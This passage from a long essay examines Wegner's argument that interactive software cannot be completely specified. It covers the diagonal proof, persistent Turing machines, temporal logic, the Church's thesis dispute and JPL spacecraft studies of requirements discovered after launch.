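He claimed that even this machine has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, because it can mimic any Turing machine and any stream of messages from its environment. (A stream is an unending sequence of inputs or outputs.) He compared it to somebody who can't play chess but plays two masters at once, as black against the first and white against the second. The player copies the first master's opening move onto the second board, copies the second master's reply back onto the first, and so on. The masters are in effect playing each other, so the player wins one game and loses the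 other, or draws both. Neither master can tell from the board where the good moves come from.

The rule for this machine fits on one line, and all the variety in its behaviour comes from outside. Wegner nevertheless counted that variety as the machine's own power, as one might credit a manager with work done by subordinates. He also used the example to distinguish interaction from the use of many computers. A thousand computers that share a problem, with all the data given at the start, can do nothing that a single Turing machine could not eventually do. Wegner thought the repeating machine could do more than a Turing machine because it keeps receiving input.

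### Why nobody can list the streams

Wegner gives the proof in nearly the same words in the 1997 article and in its final draft from the previous October, *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner, 1996). He models the input to an interactive system as an infinite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. A bank doesn't fix in advance which message to an account will be the last, and an infinite sequence is the usual mathematical way to represent this, even though no account receives infinitely many messages.

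No list can contain all such sequences, even if it is infinitely long. Each item on a list must have a definite position, such as first or five-hundredth. Finite sequences of 0s and 1s, by contrast, can all be listed by writing down the two of length one, then the four of length two, then the eight of length three, and so on. Any given finite sequence will eventually appear.

The test fails for infinite sequences, and the usual proof is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list of the infinite streams of 0s and 1s that begins as follows.

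| | 1st symbol | 2nd symbol | 3rd symbol | 4th symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Stream 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Stream 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal, in bold, reads 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 gives a new stream that begins 1, 0, 1, 0. It differs from stream 1 in the first symbol, from stream 2 in the second, and so on down the list. If $s_{n,n}$ is the $n$th symbol of the $n$th stream, the new stream $d$ has

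$$d_n = 1 - s_{n,n}$$

so it differs from every stream on the list in at least one place. The supposedly complete list has left it out. Adding it at the top doesn't help, because the same procedure applied to the longer list produces another missing stream.

### From streams to the limits of a logic

The other half of the proof is about logic. A logic has axioms, which are assumed without proof, and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is sound if all its theorems are true, and complete if every truth about its subject is a theorem. A proof is a finite text, so a computer could go through all finite texts in order of length, check each against the axioms and rules, and record the last line of each valid proof. The computer would eventually list every theorem. If the logic is sound and complete, its theorems are exactly the truths about its subject, so the computer would list every truth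 as well.

Wegner argued that nobody can list an interaction machine's computations, because each input stream produces a different one. A sound and complete logic could list all the truths about its subject, so he concluded that no such logic captures an interaction machine. For the repeating machine, the logic would have to prove a fact of the form "given this stream, the machine sends back this stream" for every stream. There are more of these facts than theorems in any logic, so some must lack a proof.

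This conclusion depends on the premise that a complete description must contain a separate theorem for each stream. The premise is open to dispute, and the article hardly discusses it. Goldin and Wegner later made the premise more explicit by equating the properties of an interaction machine with the distinct observations someone could make of it.

Wegner compared his result with Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of axioms that a computer can list proves all the truths about whole numbers. He called his proof simpler and said it "does not require diagonalization". He was right that it needs no new diagonal argument about machines, whereas Gödel had to construct one about arithmetic. But it relies on the fact that nobody can list all the infinite sequences, which mathematicians usually prove with Cantor's diagonal argument. In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and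 Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin note that Turing used Cantor's argument to find problems that his machines cannot solve.

He also described interaction machines as more strongly incomplete than the whole numbers, and the two cases do differ. Every statement about whole numbers is a finite text, so a list of all the true ones exists, although Gödel's result implies that no mechanical procedure can produce it. For the streams, no list exists at all.

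### What Wegner concluded for software

Wegner denied that anyone can specify complete behaviour, and he also saw a limit to proofs of correctness. He thought it was often possible to prove that correct behaviour exists, for example that a passenger can book a free seat. But he called it generally impossible to prove that incorrect behaviour does not exist, for example that no series of bookings, cancellations and payments will ever lead the system to sell the same seat twice. Such a proof has to hold for every stream of messages.

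He allowed that programmers could still prove programs correct under carefully stated conditions. For everything else he recommended checking results while the system runs, much as a driver watches the road and corrects the steering. A reservation system, for example, could check that a seat is still free just before confirming each sale. Goldin and Wegner similarly wrote that people who test a software system can't be sure they have found all the bugs. Sutherland had made a similar point a year earlier when he extended "Wegner's lemma" from specification to testing.

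Wegner also drew a conclusion about Brooks, whose case against complete specification rested on the habits of clients and the complexity of software. Wegner wrote that if "silver bullets" means formal system specifications, "the nonexistence of silver bullets can actually be proved". But Brooks had used the phrase for any single technique that would make programmers about ten times more productive. A team without a complete formal specification could still become far more productive, for example by buying most of its software ready-made. At best, then, Wegner proved a statement about specifications that resembles Brooks's thesis.

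Wegner also applied his result to Japan's "fifth-generation" programme. The Japanese government launched it in the 1980s to base computing on logic programming, a style in which the computer answers questions by searching for proofs. At the programme's closing session in Tokyo in 1992, Wegner argued that logic programming was too weak to model interactive systems. He later wrote, in his article's clearest statement of the in-principle reading, that the programme could not have met its software-engineering goals even with ten times the effort or ten more years.

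Goldin and Wegner explain the obstacle he had in mind. A logic program looks for an answer by trying one line of reasoning and going back to try another if the first fails. An interactive system can't undo an action that somebody has observed. Once an airline's computer has told a passenger that a seat is hers, it can't go back and see what would have happened if it had offered the seat to someone else. By committing to an action, the system gives up branches of the search that might have contained the solution.

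### Describing a reservation system by its interfaces

Wegner proposed describing interactive systems partially, through their interfaces. Besides the travel agents, desk staff and accountants in his airline example, he listed passengers who make their own reservations, flight attendants who help passengers during the flight, and builders who develop and modify the system. Each group usually needs something fairly simple, even though the system must cope with all of them at once. For example, an accountant checking that the day's payments add up doesn't need to know how the system handles a missed connection.

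He called an interface description a harness, because it restricts a system and puts it to work. A *closed* harness cuts off every other source of input, so the system behaves like an algorithm. For example, in a test, one clerk might type a fixed script of bookings into a disconnected copy of the system. An *open* harness leaves the other users connected. A travel agent may be told that a seat is free and find a moment later that a passenger has bought it. The description of the agent's interface has to allow for this, although it leaves out who the passenger was and how she paid.

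The idea was close to commercial practice at the time. Wegner pointed to Microsoft's Component Object Model, a standard for building programs out of separate parts. Each part has a directory where other programs can look up the interfaces it supports, so they can use the part without a complete description of what it does. He also compared interfaces to models in physics, which predict particular aspects of an object well without describing the whole object.

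However, the reasoning in Wegner's proof implies that a single open interface is incomplete too. A travel agent can send an unending stream of messages just as the whole airline can, and nobody can list those streams either. Wegner seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that correct behaviour is not guaranteed even for a specified mode of use, and that an interface may break down when the system is overloaded. His proposal therefore gives engineers smaller and more useful descriptions that are still incomplete.

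The proof also doesn't help anyone decide whether the list of interfaces is right. If nobody thought of the flight attendants, engineers would have to talk to the airline to discover the missing needs.

### Other versions and the missing definitions

Wegner made this claim before the 1997 article. In *Tutorial Notes*, for a conference on object-oriented programming, Wegner (1995) called the complete behaviour of interactive systems "inherently unspecifiable" and described this as a computational analogue of Gödel's incompleteness. In a fuller abstract of the talk, *Models and Paradigms of Interaction*, he said he was motivated by theorists' failure to find a formal foundation for object-oriented programming, which he attributed to the inability of algorithms to model what objects do. The 1995 talk came after Scrum started in 1993, but the Tokyo lecture was early enough that the first Scrum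 team could have known an early form of the idea.

Wegner's longer technical paper, *Interactive foundations of computing* (1998), claims that no sound and complete *first-order* logic can describe interaction machines. First-order logic, the standard kind, allows general statements about individual things, such as "every passenger has a seat", but not about all possible properties of those things. The paper presents incompleteness as a drawback that comes with greater expressive power. It adds that a system with several input streams is more expressive than one with a single stream, which would make an airline's system much more expressive than the repeating machine.

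The 2002 paper with Goldin restates the result in terms of countability. A set is countable if someone could list its members in the sense used above. According to Goldin and Wegner, a sound and complete first-order logic can model only domains with a countable set of properties, and the properties of interaction machines are generally uncountable. They then present Gödel's theorem as a corollary, which doesn't work as stated, because the truths of arithmetic are countable. Gödel showed instead that no machine can list them.

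Their title refers to a further claim, that interactive computation has to accommodate both a fact and its negation. For example, "Seat 14C is free" may be true at 9:00 and false at 9:05. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so they recommend a *paraconsistent* logic, in which it does not. A simpler remedy for this example would be to include the time in each statement, which removes the contradiction.

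The 1997 article and the 2002 paper describe an interaction machine in words, as a Turing machine with interaction added, but do not define it formally. The article remarks that the extended machines are too rich for nice mathematical models. Goldin and Wegner (1998) introduced the first formal substitute, persistent Turing machines, in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*. Goldin and three colleagues developed the model in 2004 in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*.

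A persistent Turing machine performs an endless series of ordinary computations and keeps its working memory from one to the next. At each step it combines the new input $i_n$ with the memory $m_{n-1}$ left by the previous step, and produces an output and a new memory:

$$(i_n, m_{n-1}) \mapsto (o_n, m_n)$$

If a bank account has 50 euros in memory, the input "withdraw 20" produces the output "30 left" and changes the memory to 30. The same input then produces "10 left", and the third time it produces a refusal. This model describes precisely how a reply can depend on history. But Goldin and Wegner matched it only to *sequential* interaction machines, which receive their messages in a single stream, so it doesn't cover the joint account or the airline.

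In their September 1999 report *Mathematical Models of Interactive Computing*, Wegner and Goldin went on to treat systems with many agents and defined the specification of an interactive system by its observable behaviour. Researchers outside the group were not fully satisfied with the available formalisations. *When Turing Meets Milner*, in ERCIM News, says that the notion of interaction was "still very implicit" in all those its writers could find. Erkens prefers the reactive Turing machine, a model in which a machine can send a symbol along a channel only when another agent receives it at the same moment.

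The later paper by Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin does contain numbered definitions and a theorem, but for a different kind of machine, an infinite chain of simple components that each recognise one word and pass every other word along. For any set of words, there is a chain that accepts exactly those words, even if no Turing machine can recognise the set. To build such a chain, someone would already have to know which words belong to the set. Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that the chain receives a single input at the start, so it lacks the continuing input during computation on which the 1997 proof depends.

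## What the mathematical argument does and does not prove

Wegner showed that nobody can list all the histories of an interactive system, and he concluded that nobody can completely specify such a system. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a single rule can cover more cases than any list could hold. For example, the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ describes a circle completely, even though nobody can list all its points.

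### One rule for every stream

The interactive identity machine, which sends back each message it receives, is a counterexample from Wegner's own article. It has uncountably many histories, yet the rule $o_n = i_n$ specifies it completely, because the rule determines the only acceptable output stream for any input stream. Completeness of behaviour requires only that anyone can check each output against the rule, and they can do so even if the inputs come from somebody tossing a coin forever and nobody can predict them.

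The identity machine might seem too simple to prove much because it has no memory, so the next example is a bank account, whose balance depends on earlier operations. Let $b_n$ be the balance after the $n$th operation, with $b_0 = 0$. A deposit of $d$ euros gives $b_n = b_{n-1} + d$. If a customer asks to withdraw $w$ euros and $w \le b_{n-1}$, the bank pays and $b_n = b_{n-1} - w$. Otherwise it refuses and $b_n = b_{n-1}$. One possible history begins as follows.

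| Operation | Reply | Balance afterwards (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit 100 | Accepted | 100 |
| Withdraw 30 | Paid | 70 |
| Withdraw 80 | Refused | 70 |
| Deposit 20 | Accepted | 90 |
| Withdraw 80 | Paid | 10 |

The customer asks for 80 euros twice and gets different replies because each reply depends on earlier operations, as Wegner emphasised. But the same few rules determine the reply to every operation in any history, even the millionth.

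Wegner also pointed out that the operations on a joint account may have no single order. A specification can deal with this by allowing more than one outcome. If the balance is 100 euros and both holders ask for 80 at about the same moment, the specification can require the bank to pay exactly one of them, without fixing which one. It only has to define which outcomes are acceptable, even though nobody can predict from it who will get the money.

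Rules like these also make it possible to prove things about all histories at once. For example, they guarantee that the balance never falls below zero. It starts at zero, and deposits only raise it. The bank pays a withdrawal only if the balance covers it, so what remains is at least zero. Since no single operation can make the balance negative, no sequence of operations can. This short proof rules out one kind of incorrect behaviour across uncountably many streams, although Wegner thought it generally impossible to prove that incorrect behaviour never occurs.

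Proofs about real systems are far longer, but people have completed some. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and answers requests from other programs for as long as the machine is on, so it is a good example of what Wegner called an interactive system. The team assumed that some things work correctly, including the hardware and the compiler that translates the C code for it.

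### Languages for unending behaviour

Computer scientists had developed formal languages for specifying such systems well before 1997. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977, and he and Zohar Manna later wrote a standard textbook on it. The logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol $\Box$ means "now and at every later moment", and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". With an arrow for "if … then", the rule that every request is eventually answered becomes

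$$\Box(\text{request} \to \Diamond\,\text{answer})$$

A history with one request at moment 3 and an answer at moment 7 satisfies the formula, while a history with a request at moment 5 and no answer afterwards violates it. An observer could never be sure of the violation, because the answer might still come, but the formula divides all possible histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

This rule is too permissive to be much use by itself. A reservation system that replied "no" to everybody would satisfy it. So would one that waited for ten requests and then sent a single answer, since that answer comes after all ten. Engineers who want a separate answer to each request within two seconds can write that in an extended version of the logic, but they first have to realise that they want it.

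Wegner knew of this work and cited Manna and Pnueli's 1992 textbook, *The Temporal Logic of Reactive and Concurrent Systems: Specification*, to support his view that algorithms cannot model processes that run forever, such as operating systems. That may be a fair reading if an algorithm has to stop, but the book is about how to specify these processes.

Focus, a method that Manfred Broy and Ketil Stølen set out in a 2001 book, treats streams directly. As Koutsoumpas (2015), in *A Formal Approach based on Fuzzy Logic*, summarises it, Focus represents the behaviour of a component by a function

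$$F : \vec{I} \to \wp(\vec{O})$$

Here $\vec{I}$ and $\vec{O}$ are the sets of all possible input and output histories, and $\wp(\vec{O})$ is the set of all subsets of $\vec{O}$. For each input history, $F$ gives the set of output histories the component may produce. For the identity machine this set has one member, the input itself. For the joint account it can have two members, one in which the first holder gets the money and one in which the second does.

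Focus can also divide time into intervals and record the messages that arrive in each, so it can model Wegner's interest-bearing account, whose balance depends on when the customer deposits money. The number of input histories does not prevent this, just as $f(x) = x^2$ is well defined for uncountably many numbers.

Koutsoumpas does find a difficulty with Focus, but it comes earlier in the process. People state requirements in ordinary language, which is vague, so engineers have to go back and forth between the requirements and the formal specification until the specification is precise enough. One of his examples is a power plant that receives weather reports. If its owners want high output when the temperature is high, someone has to decide what counts as high. He suggests using degrees of truth, so that 20°C is high to degree 0.3, 25°C to degree 0.6 and 30°C to degree 0.9. This lets formal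 work start sooner, but people still have to choose the numbers, because they can't be derived from theorems about streams.

### More behaviours than texts

A better version of the counting argument compares the number of possible behaviours with the number of possible specifications. A specification is a finite text, so there are only countably many. To see that there are more behaviours, take any set $A$ of whole numbers and imagine a machine that answers its $n$th message with 1 if $n$ is in $A$ and with 0 if it isn't. If $A$ is the set of even numbers, the machine answers 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each set gives a different behaviour, and by Cantor's argument there are uncountably many sets. Almost all behaviours therefore have no specification in any given language.

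No amount of effort would remove this limit, but it never affects anyone who writes software, because a program is itself a finite text. Together with the definition of its programming language, the program determines which outputs can follow any stream of inputs. Every behaviour that a programmer can produce therefore has at least one complete finite description.

Goldin's work on persistent Turing machines, which keep their memory from one computation to the next, also gives a reason to doubt Wegner's claim that complete behaviour is unspecifiable. In the panel discussion *The Role of Agent Interaction in Models of Computing* (Wegner, Arbab and colleagues, 2005), she mentions that there is a universal persistent Turing machine, which can simulate any other if given a finite description of it. She also proposes the thesis that persistent Turing machines can perform any sequential interactive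 computation. If she is right, every system that handles its messages one at a time has a complete finite description.

This limit does not apply to the infinite chains of components that Wegner and colleagues introduced with Eberbach and Burgin. There is a chain for every set of words, and there are more such sets than finite texts. Most of the chains therefore have no finite description, so nobody could tell an engineer how to build them.

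Specification languages can even describe things that no program can do. Cockshott and Michaelson cite an argument by Hayes and Jones that specifications need not be executable. For example, a specification could say "when a user submits a program, reply whether it will ever stop." Every submission has one correct reply, but Turing proved that no program can always give it. So engineers can specify systems they cannot build, which is roughly the opposite of the problem Wegner described.

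None of this makes a program a good specification of itself. Suppose a programmer types $<$ instead of $\le$ in the bank's withdrawal rule. The program now refuses a customer who has 70 euros and asks for all 70. The program matches its own text by definition, so comparing the two can't reveal the mistake. To find it, somebody has to learn from the bank that customers should be able to empty their accounts.

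### Unproved truths about a known machine

A complete description of a machine doesn't guarantee that anyone can prove everything that is true of it. For example, a machine could reply "yes" to its $n$th message if $2n + 2$ is the sum of two prime numbers, and "no" otherwise. It replies "yes" to the first three messages, since $4 = 2 + 2$, $6 = 3 + 3$ and $8 = 3 + 5$. The program is only a few lines long and determines every reply. Yet nobody knows whether the machine will ever reply "no", because mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture since 1742. Interaction doesn't cause this difficulty, since the question would be no easier if every message were blank.

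The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a tutor's comments on student critiques of the 1997 article, makes a related objection. Arithmetic can serve as a theory of algorithms on whole numbers, and Gödel showed that arithmetic is incomplete, so incompleteness can't be what separates interactive systems from ordinary algorithms. Wegner's article already contained a possible reply, that interaction machines are *more strongly* incomplete than the whole numbers because nobody can list their computations.

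This reply changes the meaning of "incomplete". Gödel found sentences in the language of arithmetic that are true but unprovable. A logic with finite sentences has no names for most individual streams, so it contains no sentence, provable or unprovable, about what the identity machine does with one of them. Elementary geometry also has no names for most of the points on a circle, but Alfred Tarski proved that it is complete, meaning that its axioms settle every sentence in its language.

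Even some logics of infinite sequences are complete. By 1980 logicians had found a sound and complete proof system for the basic version of temporal logic, in which "request" and "answer" are simply true or false at each moment. Versions that can also express enough about numbers are incomplete, for much the same reason that arithmetic is. The number of possible streams therefore does not by itself rule out a complete logic, although Wegner's proof depends on assuming that it does.

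Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, offers a different theorem as a mathematical proof of Wegner's thesis. Suppose a Turing machine could list all the functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that take a whole number, always return one, and are computable. Define

$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$$

If the list begins with $n$, $n^2$ and $2n$, then $g(1) = 2$, $g(2) = 5$ and $g(3) = 7$. So $g$ differs from each function on the list for at least one input. But anyone with the listing machine could compute $g$, so $g$ is computable and the list was not complete.

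The proof is correct, but every function in it takes one number and returns one number. It therefore shows a limit on ordinary algorithms, but not what interaction adds to them. Ammon also infers that no general algorithm can verify all programs. That is true, but it also holds for programs that read their whole input at the start.

### The dispute over Church's thesis

Most of Wegner's published critics attacked a different claim, that interaction machines can compute things that Turing machines can't. If they could, Church's thesis would be false, or at least much narrower than most computer scientists believed. The dispute matters here because a new kind of machine might have needed a new kind of specification.

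Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, observed that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. In a sentence that Ammon quotes, they wrote that "interaction machines cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine can compute. For example, an ordinary Turing machine can work out the balance of the bank account from any finite list of deposits and withdrawals on its tape.

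Goldin accepts this in her contribution to the 2005 panel. She writes that Church's thesis remains true of functions, which turn a complete input into an output, but that an operating system doesn't compute a function in this sense. She blames the confusion on the word "algorithm". In the 1960s computer scientists put algorithms at the centre of their new subject, but their textbooks disagreed about what an algorithm was, and one included a procedure for making potato vodka. Many people then concluded that a Turing machine can do anything a computer can do, which she calls the "Turing Thesis myth". So the two sides agree about functions, and their remaining disagreement is largely about what to call computation.

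Aaronson was less patient. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, he calls Wegner and Goldin's case a "simple misunderstanding" and answers it with a parody. The joke in the title is presumably that attaching a toaster to a Turing machine lets it make toast but not compute anything new. The comparison is a little unfair, because a message from a user affects the rest of the computation and toast doesn't.

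Cockshott and Michaelson gave a more careful argument. The teletypes of Turing's day could punch every keystroke onto paper tape. Suppose someone records everything people type into a computer during its working life, which is always finite, and then feeds the tape to a second, identical computer with the same program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. Programmers have often used this procedure for testing. Cockshott and Michaelson also note that Turing's test for machine intelligence involves a computer exchanging typed messages with a person, and that he saw no need for a new kind of machine to do this.

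Goldin answers that later inputs can depend on earlier outputs, as with the self-driving car, so no recording exists when the first computer starts work. This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument about the program. Both computers run the same program, and it needed no extra power to deal with a live user. The second computer needed a recording to replace the person at the first computer's keyboard.

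Cockshott and Michaelson also showed how to turn an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. The ordinary machine has one tape for input, one for output and one for working notes. Wherever it would stop, the modified machine instead returns to its starting state and reads the next input, keeping its notes. Cockshott and Michaelson concluded that a persistent Turing machine is just a Turing machine that never stops.

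Goldin compares machines by the infinite sequences of inputs and outputs they can produce. By that measure, a machine with memory can do more than a series of separate computations without it. A bank with no memory, for example, could not use the balance to decide how to answer a request for 80 euros. She takes this result, together with the Sequential Interaction Thesis, as proof of Wegner's conjecture that interaction is more expressive. But each step is still an ordinary computation with some stored data, so it is unclear why describing the machine should need anything new. She acknowledges that nobody had yet proved Wegner's other conjecture, that interaction with many agents is more expressive than interaction with one.

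Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann tried to make Wegner's idea precise. They pointed out that the study of machines with infinite input streams was not new (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann 2000). In *On Algorithms and Interaction* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann 2001), an interactive machine turns one infinite stream into another, and the functions it computes are "limit-continuous", which roughly means that any finite part of the output depends on only a finite part of the input. For example, a bank's reply today can't depend on next year's withdrawals. Even an endless computation can therefore be described through the finite computations that make it up.

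Wiedermann and van Leeuwen did find a kind of system that goes beyond Turing machines, which they described in *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001). Its architecture and functions may change while it runs, as when an airline replaces parts of its reservation system without shutting it down. They modelled this as a "lineage", a sequence of machines in which each takes over from the one before. According to ERCIM, a European research consortium, lineages are equivalent to interactive Turing machines with "advice", which is outside information that depends on how far the computation has got, not on the messages received. These machines are provably more powerful than Turing machines, including Turing machines that work on infinite streams.

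The extra power comes from assuming that no program has to generate the advice or the upgrades. If the upgrades followed a computable rule, an ordinary machine could work out each new version and then run it. The theorem therefore supports a modest version of Wegner's claim, that nobody can specify today everything a system will do after programmers change it in ways they haven't yet thought of. Designers can still completely specify the version they are building. The theorem also applies only if the upgrades continue forever, because one finite program could contain any finite number of versions.

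### The environment and what people want from the system

The Edinburgh tutor also objected that the modeller chooses the boundary between a system and its environment. A modeller who describes two interacting agents together has a concurrent system, which Wegner agreed an algorithm could model. If the modeller describes only one agent and calls the other its environment, that agent is an interaction machine, although neither agent has changed. The claim that logic can't completely describe an interaction machine is then true but rather empty, because the modeller has left something out on purpose. Wegner accepted that an algorithmic system can have parts that are not algorithmic when taken separately, which he called untidy but didn't think fatal.

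In practice, engineers can redraw the boundary to include a second computer if they have its program, but they can't include the passengers, because nobody has a program for them. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2006) made this point in Wegner's defence, arguing that one has to start running a program to find out what the user will enter next.

This part of Wegner's argument holds, and some of his critics accept it. The Edinburgh tutor thought the article had a good idea about systems that people can only partly model because they interact with their environment. Cockshott and Michaelson made the point in terms of information, imagining a computer with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds $2^{19}$ bits, or 64 kilobytes. If the computer receives no input, a description of about $2^{19} + 1$ bits is enough to reproduce everything it will ever write, however large the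 disk. Once it has a keyboard or a network connection, it can store information that was never on the chip. They conceded that Wegner's distinction has "some practical validity" to the extent that it matches the distinction between computers with and without input.

A complete specification of the bank's program, then, covers every possible sequence of withdrawals, but we can't tell from it which sequence will occur. In the notation $D, S \vdash R$, the specification $S$ can be complete while the domain assumptions $D$ remain uncertain. The bank might specify that the system answers every request within two seconds as long as no more than 1,000 arrive per second, but still not know whether customers will stay within that limit. Wegner's point is similar to Lehman's about unlisted assumptions, although Wegner argued for it differently.

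In the 2005 panel, Farhad Arbab, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, drew a practical lesson from the mathematical argument. He advised designers to treat each component's environment as unknowable, even when they could find out what it is. Designing this defensively leaves fewer hidden assumptions, which makes components more robust and easier to reuse. As with Wegner's interfaces, designers can follow this advice whether or not they accept his mathematics.

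None of this establishes Humphrey's principle, which is about what users need. Suppose the bank is deciding whether to refuse withdrawals that exceed the balance or to allow small overdrafts for a fee. Either rule is easy to specify for every possible history. Customers may not know which rule they prefer until a shop declines their card, but they are choosing between only two rules, so their uncertainty does not depend on anything infinite.

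Either claim can hold where the other does not apply. For example, a new payroll program might read all its data at the start, print a report and stop. Wegner's argument doesn't apply to this program because it takes no input while it runs. The finance staff may still discover, when they see the first report, that they need overtime broken down by department, as Humphrey would have expected. An echo service, which network engineers use to check that a connection works, sends back whatever it receives. It is therefore an identity machine, and Wegner's argument applies to it in full, but the engineers know exactly what they want from it before they use it.

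Sutherland's argument therefore needs a further premise connecting unpredictable messages with unknown needs. A supporter could supply one by saying that users are part of the environment and that their needs are as hard to predict as their messages. That may well be true of new systems, but it is McCracken and Jackson's argument about how software changes its users, and counting infinite streams does not strengthen it.

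## Field studies and surveys of when requirements are discovered

A strict reading makes Humphrey's principle very hard to refute. He wrote that the requirements of a new system will not be *completely* known until after people have used it, so even one trivial requirement discovered after release confirms the principle for that system. Suppose a project has 240 requirements, and its analysts have a 99% chance of finding each one before release, independently of the others. The chance that they find all of them is $0.99^{240} \approx 0.09$. About nine in ten such projects would confirm the principle, even though the analysts missed only two or three requirements on average and could have found those too.

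The more useful questions are how many requirements appear only after use, how important they are, and whether more effort could have found them earlier. Humphrey was right about something important if careful teams keep learning about major needs only after release. If the late discoveries are a few minor needs that another meeting would have uncovered, the principle is still true on the strict reading but gives no reason to change how people build software.

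To answer these questions, researchers need records of when and why each requirement came up, but few have collected them. Such records are also useful in practice. *Causes of requirement change* (2012), a systematic literature review, points out that knowing why requirements change can help people make better decisions and manage the changes.

### Sorting late requirements by cause

A requirement can arrive late for reasons other than discovery through use. Harker, Eason and Dobson (1993), in *The change and evolution of requirements as a challenge to the practice*, divided changing requirements into five classes by the source of the change. These classes help to separate requirements discovered through use from those that arrive late for other reasons.

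| Class | Source of the requirement | Support for Humphrey's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable | A change in the world around the system | None |
| Emergent | A better understanding of the problem during development | Only if people gained it by trying the system |
| Consequential | Use of the delivered system | Direct |
| Adaptive | Different users or sites needing to tailor the system | Some, if nobody could have asked them beforehand |
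| Migration | A gradual move from the old system to the new one | Little |

*Enduring and volatile requirements* (Sommerville, 2008) gives a hospital as an example of the mutable class. If the way patient care is funded changes, the hospital may have to collect different information about treatments. The clinic whose patients reserve too many slots has a consequential requirement, the kind McCracken and Jackson had in mind. Sommerville keeps the mutable, emergent and consequential classes but replaces the other two with "compatibility" requirements, which depend on an organisation's other systems and processes.

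Emergent requirements are not always evidence of Humphrey's principle, because people can discover them before anyone uses the software. O'Reilly's *Requirements change*, from a standard textbook on software engineering, states that the requirements for large systems are "bound to be incomplete" because such systems often address "wicked" problems, which nobody can completely define. But the textbook describes people's understanding as changing during development. For example, a customer might realise at a design meeting that the system must handle part-time staff, which the first requirements document left out.

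### Seven spacecraft after launch

The most detailed records of requirements discovered after a system went into service come from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates robotic spacecraft for NASA. Its operators file a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if nothing is broken. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999, including the Galileo mission to Jupiter and the Cassini mission to Saturn. They sorted the reports by how engineers responded.

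| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Changed procedures, documents, software on the ground or something else outside the flight software | 145 |
| Corrected the flight software's code only | 15 |
| Added a new requirement for the flight software | 11 |
| Corrected the flight software's design | 9 |
| Other flight-software cases, including five that could not yet be classified | 9 |

Only 11 of the 189 reports, or about 6%, led to a new requirement for the flight software. In all 11 cases, the engineers added something that the original requirements had not mentioned, rather than correcting a requirement that had been wrong.

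Seven of the additions dealt with rare events. In one case, two redundant units both failed, which flooded a message queue and made the computer restart. In another, a cloud of debris blocked the spacecraft's view, making it hard for the spacecraft to work out its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems, including a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned and electrical noise that made some sensors give false readings.

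These gaps are real, but they differ somewhat from the ones Humphrey described. Lutz and Mikulski use "requirement" for what the flight software must do, which Zave and Jackson call a specification. The requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense hardly changed. Everybody knew before launch that the spacecraft should be able to find its position, but the engineers had wrongly assumed that nothing would block its view. The damaged solar panel is a similar case. The 11 additions are therefore good evidence for Lehman's claim that every real-world program depends on assumptions nobody has listed, but much weaker evidence that users find out what they want by using a system.

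In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski went back to the same 189 reports and found seven in which the operators met a new requirement by changing a procedure rather than the software. In one, a program had stopped abnormally, and the operators realised that they needed a way to recover the commands it had not yet carried out. They seem to have noticed this need only when it arose. These seven bring the total to 18 reports with new requirements, or just under 10%.

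Another seven reports came from confusion about requirements that already existed. For example, the software for one instrument cover used "deploy" to mean closing the cover. This surprised the operators, but the designers had intended it. Counting every surprised user as a missing requirement would therefore overstate the evidence for Humphrey's principle. A user might reasonably argue, however, that "deploy" should never have meant "close".

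Lutz and Mikulski doubted that more work before launch could have found the missing requirements. The cases involved subtle or unexpected circumstances that would have been expensive to foresee, and they found it difficult to see how the laboratory could readily change its requirements process to prevent them. But they still recommended more analysis of hazards and failures before launch, so they evidently thought it would catch some of these cases. An engineer could have asked what happens to the message queue if both units fail, but probably would not have thought to ask about the debris.

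Even a foreseeable requirement may not be worth writing down. In November 1999 the spacecraft Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the instrument that measured which way it was pointing, and engineers radioed up new software that used the on-board camera instead. This change was much larger than any of the 11 additions. Instrument failures are foreseeable, but writing and testing replacement software in advance for every instrument that might fail would have cost a great deal, and most of it would never have been used. A late requirement may therefore show only that a team made a sensible choice about when to stop writing requirements. Late requirements of this kind support the empirical reading of the principle but not the in-principle one.

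The choice of reports probably also leaves out some of the discoveries Humphrey had in mind. Lutz and Mikulski looked only at critical anomalies, and an operator who wanted a clearer display or a quicker way to send a routine command is unlikely to have filed a critical report. They also excluded planned updates, such as the new software a spacecraft receives before it reaches a planet, arguing that these do not normally reflect the discovery of new requirements. That is reasonable, but operators may have asked for changes in these updates because of what they had learned on the way.

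A smaller problem with treating everything after launch as use is that some late discoveries may have come from tests rather than from operating the spacecraft. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, a related analysis of 199 critical reports from the same seven spacecraft, Lutz and Mikulski found that 29% of the anomalies involved system testing, because engineers keep testing software updates throughout a mission.

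### What testing finds before launch

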